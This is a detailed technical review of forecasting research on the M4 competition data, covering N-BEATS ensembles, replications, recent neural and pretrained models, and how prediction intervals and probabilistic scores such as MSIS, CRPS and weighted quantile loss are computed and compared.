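These scores do refute the idea that a network needs a statistical component to forecast such data well. They are weaker evidence that N-BEATS would have won M4, because Oreshkin and colleagues worked after the organisers had published the outcomes. They followed the right procedure for tuning, which was to withhold the last horizon of the training data, choose the settings on it, and then retrain on everything. But they also compared alternative designs on the M4 test data itself. Their tables cover ensembles of 18 networks, with these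 OWA scores:

| Design | Generic, yearly | Generic, monthly | Trend and seasonality, yearly | Trend and seasonality, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full N-BEATS | 0.776 | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.819 |
| Every block receives the original window | 0.780 | 0.852 | 0.776 | 0.857 |
| Only the last block forecasts | 0.774 | 0.840 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Plain deep network, with neither feature | 0.948 | 1.095 | 0.771 | 1.085 |

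On yearly data, the network's design made little difference, except that the plain generic network did badly until it was given fixed curves. On monthly data, both versions of the plain network did worse than Naive2. Depth alone was evidently no advantage there, which may help explain why several machine learning entries did so poorly in 2018.

Excluding the plain network, the alternative designs scored between 0.808 and 0.836 overall. The choice of design can therefore change the score by about as much as N-BEATS's whole lead over ES-RNN. Anyone who chose a design after seeing the test scores would have an advantage that Smyl lacked, though nothing in the paper suggests that this happened.

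Results on other data make overfitting to M4 less likely. The same architecture had the lowest average error on M3 and on the 2011 tourism data, though those outcomes were public too. On M3's yearly series, its sMAPE was 15.93%, compared with 15.23% for an earlier method that Smyl had developed with Karthik Kuber.

*ModelRadar*, an independent comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues, also supports this family of networks. NHITS, which came first, is a descendant of N-BEATS that uses similar blocks and also processes the series at several time scales. However, exponential smoothing and Theta handled anomalous observations better.

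### How much the ensemble contributes

Each version of N-BEATS takes the median forecast of 180 networks. The networks cover every combination of three training losses and six window lengths, with ten random starts for each. The pooled version apparently uses all 360 networks.

Each of Smyl's ES-RNN forecasts was also an average of dozens, so using an ensemble wasn't an unfair advantage. The result also holds with 18 networks instead of 180. With one network for each combination of loss and window length, the generic version scored 0.803 and the trend-and-seasonality version 0.800, both better than ES-RNN's 0.821. On yearly data alone, though, the smaller generic ensemble scored 0.776, practically the same as ES-RNN's 0.778.

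Eighteen networks are still an ensemble, and the paper's tables don't include a score for a single network. The best available estimate of that score is 0.855, from other researchers' reruns of N-BEATS. If that figure is fair to the method, averaging lowers the score by about 7%, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the first 18 networks, and a single N-BEATS network would have finished behind both ES-RNN and FFORMA.

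### Simple learners in sktime

Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, tested standard machine learning methods that learn from one series at a time, unlike N-BEATS, which is an elaborate global network. They began by rerunning most of M4's benchmarks with sktime, an open-source Python toolbox.

In Löning and Király's replication, the naive forecasts matched the published ones exactly, and the statistical methods differed by a few percent at most frequencies. The two neural benchmarks changed much more. On monthly data, the basic feed-forward network's sMAPE was 28% lower than in 2018 and the recurrent network's was 31% lower, which Löning and Király suspect was due to improvements in the underlying software. Both networks were still less accurate than Naive2 overall, but the organisers' figures had clearly understated what simple networks could do. Löning and Király also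 found that the contest's R and Python code tested for seasonality inconsistently, and corrected for this.

When rerun on yearly data, Legaki and Koutsouri's Theta variant, the best statistical method, scored 0.776, against 0.788 for the original entry and 0.778 for ES-RNN. Reimplementing it was enough to move it ahead of ES-RNN at the top of the yearly ranking.

Löning and Király then built simple hybrids. They ran the Theta variant on a series, trained a machine learning method on its errors in the training data, and added the predicted errors to the forecast. The hybrids improved on Theta only at the higher frequencies, though the abstract says more generally that they "can boost the performance of statistical models". A random forest, which averages many decision trees, improved Theta's OWA from 1.009 to 0.985 on hourly data and from 0.996 to 0.988 on daily data. It worsened the OWA from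 0.776 to 0.864 on yearly data and from 0.904 to 0.932 on monthly data. A plausible reason is that a good method's errors on a short series are mostly noise, which the forest learns.

Without Theta, the random forest barely beat Naive2 on yearly data (0.967) and monthly data (0.994), even after seasonal adjustment. On hourly data it scored 0.493, close to FFORMA's 0.484 and not far behind ES-RNN's 0.440. The Theta variant scored 1.009 on hourly data, and Comb scored 1.506.

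The length of the hourly series, at least 700 training observations each, does not seem to explain this result by itself. The daily series are more than twice as long on average, yet the random forest scored 1.078 on them, worse than Naive2. Length seems to help only when a series has a strong, regular pattern to learn, as many hourly series do and most daily financial series do not.

### M4 as a "short-term forecasting" test

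Many recent deep learning papers use M4 to test "short-term forecasting" and use other data, such as weather and electrical transformer temperatures, for long-term tests. Seven papers from between October 2025 and October 2026 give an idea of how such models compare with the methods of 2018 and 2019.

Three of the seven adapt a language model to forecasting. *STELLA* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the model written descriptions of each series' trend and seasonality. *One-for-All* (Dey, Dev and Schoen-Phelan, 2026) trains only a small number of added weights to save memory. *IMRouter* (2026) sends different patterns to different specialised subnetworks.

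The other four approaches are more varied. The network in *LeapTS* (2026) sets how many steps it forecasts at a time, and *Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) pretrains a network on artificial series. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) assembles a forecaster from the best-performing parts of existing networks, and *DrafTS* (2026) adds a correction stage to existing networks.

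The table gives the OWA each paper reports for its own model, or for the best version of that model. The last two columns show how far that score is above the 0.821 of ES-RNN and the 0.795 of the original N-BEATS.

| Paper | Own model | N-BEATS rerun | Above ES-RNN | Above original N-BEATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LeapTS* | 0.834 | 0.855 | 2% | 5% |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.855 | 3% | 6% |
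| *IMRouter* | 0.844 | None | 3% | 6% |
| *Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models* | 0.849 | None | 3% | 7% |
| *Beyond Holistic Models* | 0.869 | None | 6% | 9% |
| *DrafTS* | 0.890 | None | 8% | 12% |
| Dey and colleagues | 0.90 | None | 10% | 13% |

None of the seven models matches the 2018 winner, let alone N-BEATS. Only LeapTS beats the runner-up, FFORMA, which scored 0.838. The last three also do worse than Legaki and Koutsouri's original entry, which scored 0.861. The gains these papers report are over weaker reruns.

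The comparison with the 2018 scores looks sound. When we apply M4's official formula to the sMAPE and MASE reported for STELLA, IMRouter and One-for-All, we get the reported OWA, so the papers use the same measure as the competition.

The 0.855 for N-BEATS probably comes from tests run for TimeMixer, a 2024 network. According to a footnote in *LETS Forecast* (2025), TimeMixer's developers removed the ensemble from N-BEATS to make the comparison fair. The N-BEATS figures in Fan and colleagues' paper and *LeapTS* match at every frequency, which suggests that both papers took them from a shared set of results.

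Comparing single networks is a reasonable way to find out which architecture is better, but it does not show which method forecasts M4 best. A reader who sees only these tables would not learn that ES-RNN, a method from 2018, did better than everything in them. Including ES-RNN's public forecasts, as *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* did, would fix this.

Reruns of the same network also produce different scores. TimesNet, a popular baseline from 2023, scores 0.851 in STELLA's table and 0.955 in IMRouter's. TimeMixer scores 0.840 in *LeapTS* and 0.993 in *DrafTS*. These differences of 12% and 18% are far larger than the new models' improvements over these baselines. STELLA's OWA is 1% better than that of TimesNet, which Fan and colleagues call the state of the art in short-term forecasting, and LeapTS's is less than 1% better than TimeMixer's.

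Some of the papers show little familiarity with M4. Fan and colleagues describe it as a collection of marketing series. A table in *LeapTS* labels the yearly data "Demographic", although only 5% of the yearly series are demographic. The same table lists no validation set for M4, so it is unclear how the researchers chose their settings without using the test data. Dey and colleagues say their model has the lowest MASE of the methods they compared, 1.70, but their table lists 1.60 for two others.

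Results by frequency show where the newer networks fall behind:

| Method | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| N-BEATS, 180 generic networks | 0.765 | 0.820 |
| N-BEATS rerun without the ensemble | 0.794 | 0.880 |
| *LeapTS* | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.783 | 0.875 |

LeapTS and STELLA are level with ES-RNN on yearly data but 3% to 5% behind on monthly data. The lack of ensembling could explain the monthly gap. The original generic N-BEATS has a 4% lower error than the rerun on yearly data and a 7% lower error on monthly data, and averaging also helped ES-RNN and the median of four models more on monthly series than on yearly ones. Short inputs may also contribute. Fan and colleagues use a window of twice the horizon, which covers only three years of each monthly series, while some networks in the N-BEATS ensemble use more than ten years.

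The newer architectures may therefore be better than their scores suggest. If averaging cut LeapTS's error by 7%, as it apparently did for N-BEATS, LeapTS would score about 0.78 and beat every result described here. Its developers ran each experiment five times, so they could have done a first test with little extra work by averaging the five sets of forecasts.

### What the accuracy costs

Training one N-BEATS network for each frequency takes between 30 minutes and two hours on a GPU, so training an ensemble of 18 on a single GPU takes 9 to 36 hours, and an ensemble of 180 takes 90 to 360 hours. The smaller ensemble makes better use of computing time, since the other 162 networks lower the error by less than 1%.

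The organisers' combination of 200 networks was also slow, taking two weeks to forecast 1,045 series. Statistical forecasts can be far faster. Löning and Király's version of the Theta variant needs about eight minutes for all 100,000 M4 series, on as many processors as the organisers used. Its sMAPE and MASE correspond to an official OWA of 0.855, the same as that of the N-BEATS rerun without an ensemble.

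Theta's forecasts took eight minutes to compute. The full N-BEATS ensemble's OWA is 2% lower than Theta's on yearly data and 9% lower on monthly data, so its extra computation is easier to justify on monthly data.

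## Prediction intervals and M4 as a probabilistic benchmark

M4 entrants could also submit a 95% prediction interval for every value they forecast, and 18 did so for all 100,000 series. Most of these intervals were too narrow, especially on yearly data. The intervals from ES-RNN and FFORMA, which had the best point forecasts, came much closer to 95% coverage. Researchers have since used the M4 data to score forecasts of the whole distribution, using different measures and averages from the contest's.

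### How M4 scored intervals

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a method's intervals, so 95% intervals should have a coverage of 0.95. Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, because a forecaster could reach 0.95 by giving enormous intervals for 95% of the values and intervals that are bound to miss for the rest. The organisers therefore ranked entries by the mean scaled interval score (MSIS) and also published each method's distance from 0.95 coverage, as Institute For the Future explains.

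MSIS adds the width of an interval to a penalty for any outcome outside it. For intervals from $L_t$ to $U_t$ over a horizon of $h$ steps:

$$\text{MSIS} = \frac{1}{s\,h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}\left[(U_t-L_t)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(L_t-y_t)^+ +\frac{2}{\alpha}(y_t-U_t)^+\right]$$

The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. The scale $s$ is the denominator of MASE. For 95% intervals, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the observed value falls outside the interval.

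Suppose an interval runs from 120 to 150 and the outcome is 155. The score is 30 + 40 × 5 = 230, or 23 after dividing by a scale of 10. An interval from 110 to 160 would have had a scaled score of only 5. If the outcome had been 149, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 3 against 5.

The factor of 40 gives forecasters a reason to report their true 95% intervals. Raising the upper bound by 1 adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 40 whenever the outcome is above the new bound. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best interval leaves a 2.5% chance of an outcome on each side.

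Intervals that are too narrow cost more than intervals that are too wide by the same proportion. For outcomes with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average scores before scaling are:

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% too narrow | 83% | 2.74σ | 3.12σ | 5.86σ |
| Correct | 95% | 3.92σ | 0.76σ | 4.68σ |
| 30% too wide | 99% | 5.10σ | 0.14σ | 5.23σ |

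The narrow interval raises the score by 25% and the wide one by 12%. A forecaster who is unsure how wide to make the interval should therefore choose a wider one.

MSIS has the same drawback as MASE for comparing scores across frequencies. Castle and colleagues report that their entry, Card, scored 30.20 on yearly data and 9.49 on monthly data. Yearly series thus contributed 46% of Card's overall score of 15.18, twice their share of the collection.

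### Coverage in the contest

In their 2018 results paper, Makridakis and colleagues report that the 95% prediction intervals from ES-RNN covered 94.8% of outcomes and those from FFORMA covered 96.0%. Average coverage across the entries was below the 95% target, at 80% on yearly data and 92% on monthly data.

Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Victor Richmond Jose studied the submitted intervals in *Combining prediction intervals in the M4 competition* (2020) and concluded that the entries as a whole did not estimate uncertainty properly.

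Prediction intervals from standard software also cover too few outcomes. *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing on all of M4. Its figures imply that ARIMA's 95% intervals covered 72% of yearly outcomes and 91% of monthly ones, while those from exponential smoothing covered 84% and 93%.

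### Why the usual formulas give narrow intervals

Consider a series whose logarithm grows by a constant $g$ each year plus a random shock of size $\sigma$. After $h$ years the shocks add up to a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, so a simple 95% interval extends $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$ on either side of the forecast. This treats $g$ as known. In practice the forecaster estimates it from $n$ past changes, and any mistake grows with every further year. The variance of the forecast error is really

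$$\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{n}\right)$$

For a yearly series with 28 observations and a six-year horizon, the bracket is 7.3 instead of 6. The forecaster also has to estimate $\sigma$. If we allow for both and assume normal shocks, the simple formula has these coverages at the last step of the forecast:

| Series | Training observations | Horizon | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest yearly | 13 | 6 | 86% |
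| Typical yearly | 28 | 6 | 91% |
| Average monthly | 216 | 18 | 94% |

Short histories can thus explain part of the difference between yearly and monthly coverage, but not an average as low as 0.80.

Large shocks are another cause. Castle and colleagues fitted a model to every yearly series and examined the 630,515 resulting errors. Within two standard deviations of zero the errors looked normal, but extreme errors were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. If large jumps are as frequent as in the team's artificial series, a jump would precede about 3% of the values in a six-year forecast, and most of those values would land outside the interval.

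The remaining shortfall probably comes from the choice of model. A prediction interval formula assumes that the model is right, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a trend will level off when the model extends it. Software also chooses the model and parameters that fit past data well, so past errors are likely to be smaller than future ones.

### How the leaders built their intervals

Smyl trained a second set of ES-RNN models to produce the intervals directly instead of calculating them with formulas. The final layer of these models outputs a lower and an upper bound for each step. The training loss was MSIS without the division by $s$, because the program had already put the series on a common scale. The yearly interval network had an extra non-linear layer and trained for 29 passes through the data, compared with 12 for the point forecasts. The monthly network trained for 14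 passes instead of 10 and used up to 512 months of history instead of 272.

With this approach, the network learns from thousands of series how wide the bounds would have needed to be to contain the outcomes. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether forecasts missed because of a jump, a poor estimate or a wrong assumption about the trend.

Smyl considered training on the quantile loss at 2.5% and 97.5%, but preferred MSIS because the contest used that single formula. The two are equivalent, because the interval score before scaling is always 40 times the sum of the two quantile losses. In the earlier example, the lower bound of 120 has a loss of 0.025 × 35 = 0.875 and the upper bound of 150 has a loss of 0.975 × 5 = 4.875. Their sum is 5.75, and 40 times that is the interval score of 230.

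ES-RNN's intervals had good coverage but were slightly too high. Smyl notes that outcomes fell below the lower bound more often than they rose above the upper one.

FFORMA used a simpler method for its intervals, combining the 95% bounds of three standard methods (naive, seasonal naive and Theta) without the weights from its decision trees. The naive methods forecast no growth, so steady growth in the past counts as error and widens their intervals. This extra width probably helped, and it would fit FFORMA's coverage of slightly more than 95%.

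The Oxford team's experience with Card shows how much intervals can improve while the point forecasts stay the same. Their submitted intervals aimed to cover 90% of outcomes, though M4 scored them as 95% intervals. After the contest they switched to 95% and a new formula. With $\hat{z}$ as the forecast of the logarithm, the bounds are

$$\exp\left(\hat{z}_{T+h} \pm c\left[\text{sd}(\hat{z}_{T+h})+\frac{\pi_h}{T}\right]\right)$$

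The standard deviation, sd, comes from the usual theory, and $c$ from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The extra term $\pi_h/T$ widens the interval, most of all for short series. The team withheld the end of the training data and chose $\pi_h$ for each frequency to give good coverage and a low MSIS on it.

Card's MSIS dropped 12%, from 15.18 to 13.31, while its OWA barely changed, from 0.865 to 0.864. Some of the drop in MSIS came from the switch from 90% to 95% intervals, because with normal errors a correct 90% interval scores about 6% worse on M4's measure than a correct 95% interval. The team also had the advantage of working after the outcomes were public.

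### Combining intervals

Point forecasts are easy to average, but it isn't obvious what prediction interval should surround the average. *Investigating improvements in the accuracy of prediction intervals for combinations of forecasts* (1999) explains that a combination doesn't identify a model that could have generated the data, so there is no ready formula for its variance. A forecaster can instead combine the intervals from the individual methods, but Free Range Statistics' *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* points out that those are often poor.

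One cautious way to combine prediction intervals is to take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, as Free Range Statistics did in 2016 with two models. Other rules average the bounds, take their medians, or use an interior trimmed average, which discards the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound and averages the remaining bounds on each side. Suppose three methods give the intervals below. The last two columns show the unscaled interval score for two possible outcomes.

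| Interval | Lower | Upper | Outcome 118 | Outcome 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 104 | 126 | 22 | 382 |
| Method B | 100 | 130 | 30 | 230 |
| Method C | 85 | 175 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 96.3 | 143.7 | 47 | 47 |
| Median | 100 | 130 | 30 | 230 |
| Interior trimmed average | 92.5 | 152.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Widest range | 85 | 175 | 90 | 90 |

As with point forecasts, the average of several methods' intervals never scores worse than the mean of their individual scores. Taking the median instead removes the influence of a method whose intervals are far too wide, but also that of a single method with wider intervals when the others' are too narrow.

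Grushka-Cockayne and Jose applied six rules for combining prediction intervals to the intervals submitted to M4. Combining improved coverage and accuracy. The simple average did well when there were many series, and the median and the interior trimmed average were reliable across the whole collection. It makes sense that interior trimming worked well on M4, because it widens the average interval and most submitted intervals were too narrow.

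Two M4 entries had already combined intervals from several models. Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, weighted Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA by their accuracy on withheld parts of each series, and came fifth for both point forecasts and intervals. Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the median of their four models' bounds and came sixth for both. Later, *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) used features of each series to combine intervals, much as FFORMA does for point forecasts, and outperformed its comparison methods on M4.

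### A 2026 test of intervals on M4

Zhu and colleagues tested a new way of building prediction intervals on M4. Their method treats the future as the missing end of a series and fills it in so that the completed series has a simple repeating structure. It calculates an upper bound the same way, using a quantile loss, and places the lower bound the same distance below the point forecast. It then forecasts the last few known values from the earlier ones and widens the interval according to its errors on them.

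The table gives MSIS and the distance between actual coverage and 95%, in percentage points. DeepAR and DeepTCN are global neural networks.

| Method | MSIS, yearly | Coverage error, yearly | MSIS, monthly | Coverage error, monthly | MSIS, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 33.0 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Exponential smoothing | 35.4 | 10.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 18.3 |
| ARIMA | 53.0 | 22.6 | 9.9 | 4.1 | 21.7 |
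| DeepTCN | 68.7 | 0.5 | 23.0 | 1.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepAR | 80.9 | 8.1 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 38.4 |

DeepTCN's results on yearly data illustrate why the organisers didn't rank methods by coverage. Its coverage was almost perfect, but its MSIS was nearly twice that of exponential smoothing, whose intervals missed three times as many outcomes as they should have. DeepTCN's intervals must have been far too wide for many series, or very far from the outcomes they missed.

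Averaging coverage over frequencies can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues report an overall coverage error of only 0.18 points for their method, although the yearly error is 1.7 points. These figures are consistent only if the yearly intervals erred in one direction and the others in the other, so that the errors largely cancelled.

The new method beat everything Zhu and colleagues compared it with, but they left out the M4 entries. The intervals Card submitted in 2018 had an MSIS of 15.18, which is 7% better than the new method's. They were clearly better on yearly data and about 1% worse on monthly data. ES-RNN had the most precise intervals in the contest, ahead of Card's.

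The two networks' poor scores may also be weak evidence about such networks in general. DeepAR's point forecasts did very well on M4 when Januschowski and colleagues ran it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on hourly road traffic, DeepAR had an MSIS of 10.0, compared with 12.2 for their method and 27.2 for exponential smoothing.

### From intervals to whole distributions

A 95% interval gives only two points of a forecast distribution. A shop that accepts running out of stock on at most one day in ten needs the 90% quantile, the value that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. Many recent models therefore forecast a set of quantiles, and researchers score each one with the quantile loss that Smyl used in training. For an outcome $y$ and a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss $\rho_\tau(y,q)$ multiplies the absolute error by $\tau$ if the forecast is too low and by $1-\tau$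 if it is too high.

Suppose a model forecasts three quantiles and the outcome is 130:

| Level | Forecast | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 30 too low | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 too low | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 20 too high | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

The average loss is 3.33. With more and more levels, spread evenly between 0 and 1, twice the average approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

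$$\text{CRPS} = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y,q_\tau)\,d\tau$$

The factor of 2 makes CRPS comparable with the error of a point forecast. If a model gives the same number at every level, its CRPS equals its absolute error. With a forecast of 120 at all three levels above, the losses are 1, 5 and 9, and twice their average is 10. The model that spread its quantiles gets a lower score, 6.67, because it expressed uncertainty.

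CRPS is in the units of the data, so researchers have to scale it before they can compare series. The weighted quantile loss does this for a whole dataset at once. It doubles the average quantile loss, adds it up over all series and steps, and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes:

$$\text{wQL} = \frac{2\sum_{i,t}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\tau}\rho_\tau(y_{i,t},q_{i,t,\tau})}{\sum_{i,t}|y_{i,t}|}$$

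Here $Q$ is the number of levels and $i$ indexes the series. Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) call essentially the same quantity scaled CRPS in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, because they approximate the CRPS integral by a plain average over a set of levels.

### M4 in the benchmark collections

M4 became a standard test of probabilistic forecasts largely because it was easy to obtain. GluonTS, Amazon's open-source forecasting library, includes a ready-made dataset for each of the six M4 frequencies, with the contest's forecast horizon. Its evaluation code computes MASE, MSIS and the weighted quantile loss at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The Monash archive, which Rakshitha Godahewa and colleagues published in 2021, also stores M4 as six datasets, but its published baseline results cover only point forecasts.

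GIFT-Eval, a 2024 benchmark from Salesforce, takes its M4 data from the Monash archive. It consists of 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon, and M4 supplies six of them. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, reconstruct how the overall score works. They divide a model's weighted quantile loss on each task, $\ell_{m,d}$, by that of the seasonal naive forecast, $\ell_{0,d}$, and take the geometric mean of the ratios:

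$$R_m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{97}\sum_{d}\log\frac{\ell_{m,d}}{\ell_{0,d}}\right)$$

A geometric mean treats relative gains and losses equally. If a model has twice the seasonal naive forecast's loss on one task and half its loss on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, so the model scores the same as the seasonal naive forecast. An arithmetic mean would be 1.25, which would make the model look 25% worse.

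Oreshkin and colleagues use GIFT-Eval and the M-Series, a suite that combines M4 with M1, M3 and the tourism data. For the M-Series, they average the dataset scores, weighted by the number of series in each dataset.

| | M4 contest | GIFT-Eval | M-Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies from M4 | All six | All six | All six |
| Forecast to score | 95% interval | Quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 | Set of quantiles |
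| Scaling | Each series by its own past changes | Each dataset by its total, then by seasonal naive | Each dataset by its total |
| Weight of M4 monthly | 48% | 1% | 46% |
| Weight of M4 yearly | 23% | 1% | 22% |
| Weight of M4 hourly | 0.4% | 1% | 0.4% |

M4 provides about 70% of the series in GIFT-Eval but only 6% of the score. If a model halved its loss on M4's monthly data, its GIFT-Eval score would improve by 0.7%, while its M-Series score could improve by more than 20%. The M-Series is in effect an M4 benchmark with some older data added, but the GIFT-Eval score depends mostly on other data.

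GIFT-Eval also uses slightly different data. It has 22,974 yearly series, 26 fewer than M4, and the longest has 284 observations instead of 841. This removes some of the oddest series in M4 and is unlikely to change the rankings.

Two features of GIFT-Eval can put older methods at a disadvantage. When a statistical method exceeds the time limit on a task, the benchmark replaces its result with the seasonal naive forecast's, and Chen and Wang found that the published files don't show where this happened. The benchmark also treats some neural networks' point forecasts as if they had no uncertainty, so a network that forecasts well but gives no quantiles gets its full absolute error as its CRPS.

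### Why rankings change with the score

An invented example shows how two models can swap places. A monthly dataset contains one series with large values and one with small values:

| Series | Outcome | Scale | Interval score, A | Interval score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 250 | 30 | 40 |
| Small | 10 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

For MSIS, we divide each interval score by the scale of its series. Model A gets 4 and 12, an average of 8, and model B gets 5 and 5, an average of 5. B wins because A's interval just missed the outcome of the small series. For the weighted quantile loss, we add up the CRPS values and divide by the total of the outcomes, 1,010. A gets 0.031 and B gets 0.040, so A wins. A's failure on the small series hardly affects this result because that series makes up 1% of the total.

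If the seasonal naive forecast has a weighted quantile loss of 0.050 on the monthly data, the ratio is 0.63 for A and 0.81 for B. Suppose we add an hourly dataset on which the ratios are 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B. The geometric mean over the two datasets is then 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B, so B is ahead again. But if we weight the same ratios by M4's 48,000 monthly and 414 hourly series, A is well ahead, by 0.63 to 0.81.

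GIFT-Eval and M4 also score different quantile levels. GIFT-Eval's nine quantiles run from 0.1 to 0.9, so a very poor 95% interval doesn't affect a model's score. M4's MSIS evaluates only the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, not those between them.

Reversals of this kind also happen with real models. Oreshkin and colleagues report these scores for ARIMA, fitted to each series, and for two neural networks trained separately on each dataset:

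| Method | M-Series, scaled CRPS | M-Series, MASE | GIFT-Eval, scaled CRPS | GIFT-Eval, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.096 | 0.843 | 0.912 | 1.074 |
| N-BEATS | 0.095 | 1.134 | 0.815 | 0.937 |
| PatchTST | 0.090 | 1.613 | 0.587 | 0.848 |

On the M-Series, PatchTST has the lowest scaled CRPS of all the methods in the paper's main comparison but by far the highest MASE. ARIMA has the lowest MASE on the M-Series, but it is well behind both networks on GIFT-Eval. Whether ARIMA looks competitive or obsolete therefore depends on the benchmark and metric chosen.

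These MASE figures are also on a different scale from M4's, because Oreshkin and colleagues divide by the seasonal naive forecast's error over the forecast period, whereas M4 divides by past changes in the series. ARIMA's lower score of 0.843 therefore doesn't mean it was more accurate than the contest winner, ES-RNN, which scored 1.536.

PatchTST's split result suggests that it forecast series with large values well and many others badly. Computing the quantile loss in the original units during training can cause this. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) show that a series with values ten times as large then has ten times the influence on the network's weights, so the network learns to do well on the series that dominate the weighted quantile loss. When they computed the loss on rescaled values instead, MASE on the M-competition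 data fell by an average of 21.9% across four network designs. It is uncertain whether this explains PatchTST's scores, because Oreshkin and colleagues don't break them down by the size of the series' values.

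## Pretrained forecasting models on M4

ES-RNN and N-BEATS both learned their weights from M4's own series. A pretrained forecasting model, also called a time-series foundation model, is a large network trained once on many other series. Users then apply it to new data without fitting anything, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Google released one such model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), from Alexandria University, compared TimesFM-3 with the leading M4 entries on 1,000 monthly series. TimesFM-3 came close to ES-RNN but did not beat it.

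### From a new series to a forecast

As with ES-RNN, the program first puts each new series on a common scale. Stepka and colleagues write this step, and its reversal at the end, as

$$z_t = \frac{y_t-a}{b}, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = b\,\hat{z}_{t+h}+a$$

where the program calculates $a$ and $b$ from the history of the series. Suppose $a$ is the mean and $b$ the standard deviation. The series 100, 108, 112, 120 has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.21, so the network receives −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. If its output for the next step is 1.70, the forecast is 110 + 7.21 × 1.70, or about 122.3.

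TimesFM-3 uses a more elaborate version of this scaling, which also removes the linear trend from strongly trending series. It then cuts the history into patches of 32 observations, so a history of 281 months takes up nine patches, one of them only partly filled. The network is a transformer, which combines information from different patches using weights that depend on what the patches contain. These weights therefore differ from series to series, although the network's 330 million parameters stay the same.

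The network produces the whole forecast in one pass, in patches of 64 steps, so M4's 18-month forecasts fit into a single patch. For each step it predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the median serves as the point forecast.

In the Alexandria study, TimesFM-3 received only the past values, with no indication that they were monthly, so it had to recognise any twelve-month pattern from the data. Any ability to do this comes from its training on more than a trillion observations from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. The statistical methods received the length of the seasonal cycle but had to estimate everything else from a single series.

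### Results on long monthly series

Ebrahim and colleagues drew their sample at random from the 32,581 monthly series with at least 120 training observations. They forecast M4's official test period and compared the results with the published forecasts of the ten best M4 entries. The other pretrained models included TiRex, with 35 million parameters, and Amazon's Chronos-2, with 120 million. The "classical combination" in the table is the plain average of Theta, automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA.

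| Method | OWA | Mean rank among 22 methods |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 | 9.85 |
| ES-RNN | 0.848 | 10.72 |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 10.77 |
| Median of four models | 0.858 | 10.46 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 10.69 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 10.69 |
| Classical combination | 0.868 | 10.58 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 11.13 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.900 | 11.91 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | 0.917 | 12.76 |

FFORMA, ES-RNN and the third- and fourth-placed M4 entries beat every pretrained model. TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh. Its OWA was 6% lower than that of Legaki and Koutsouri's Theta variant, but less than 1% lower than that of the classical combination.

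Small changes in settings can change how these models rank. In its own benchmark tests, Google forecasts both the series and a copy with the signs flipped, flips the second forecast back, and averages the two. It also rules out negative forecasts when the history has no negative values. With these settings, TimesFM-3 scored 0.857 and moved ahead of Chronos-2.

FFORMA and ES-RNN had the advantage of training on the M4 collection. TimesFM-3 did not train on it, if its documentation is complete, but its developers had eight more years of research to draw on.

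For each series, Ebrahim and colleagues ranked 22 methods by MASE, then averaged each method's ranks. Under the test they used, two mean ranks differ significantly only if they are more than 1.04 apart. FFORMA had the best mean rank, and nine other methods were within 1.04 of it, including ES-RNN, the three leading pretrained models and the classical combination.

The ten methods may still differ in accuracy. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of series, so on all 48,000 monthly series it would be about 0.15, and every gap between FFORMA and the other methods in the table would exceed it.

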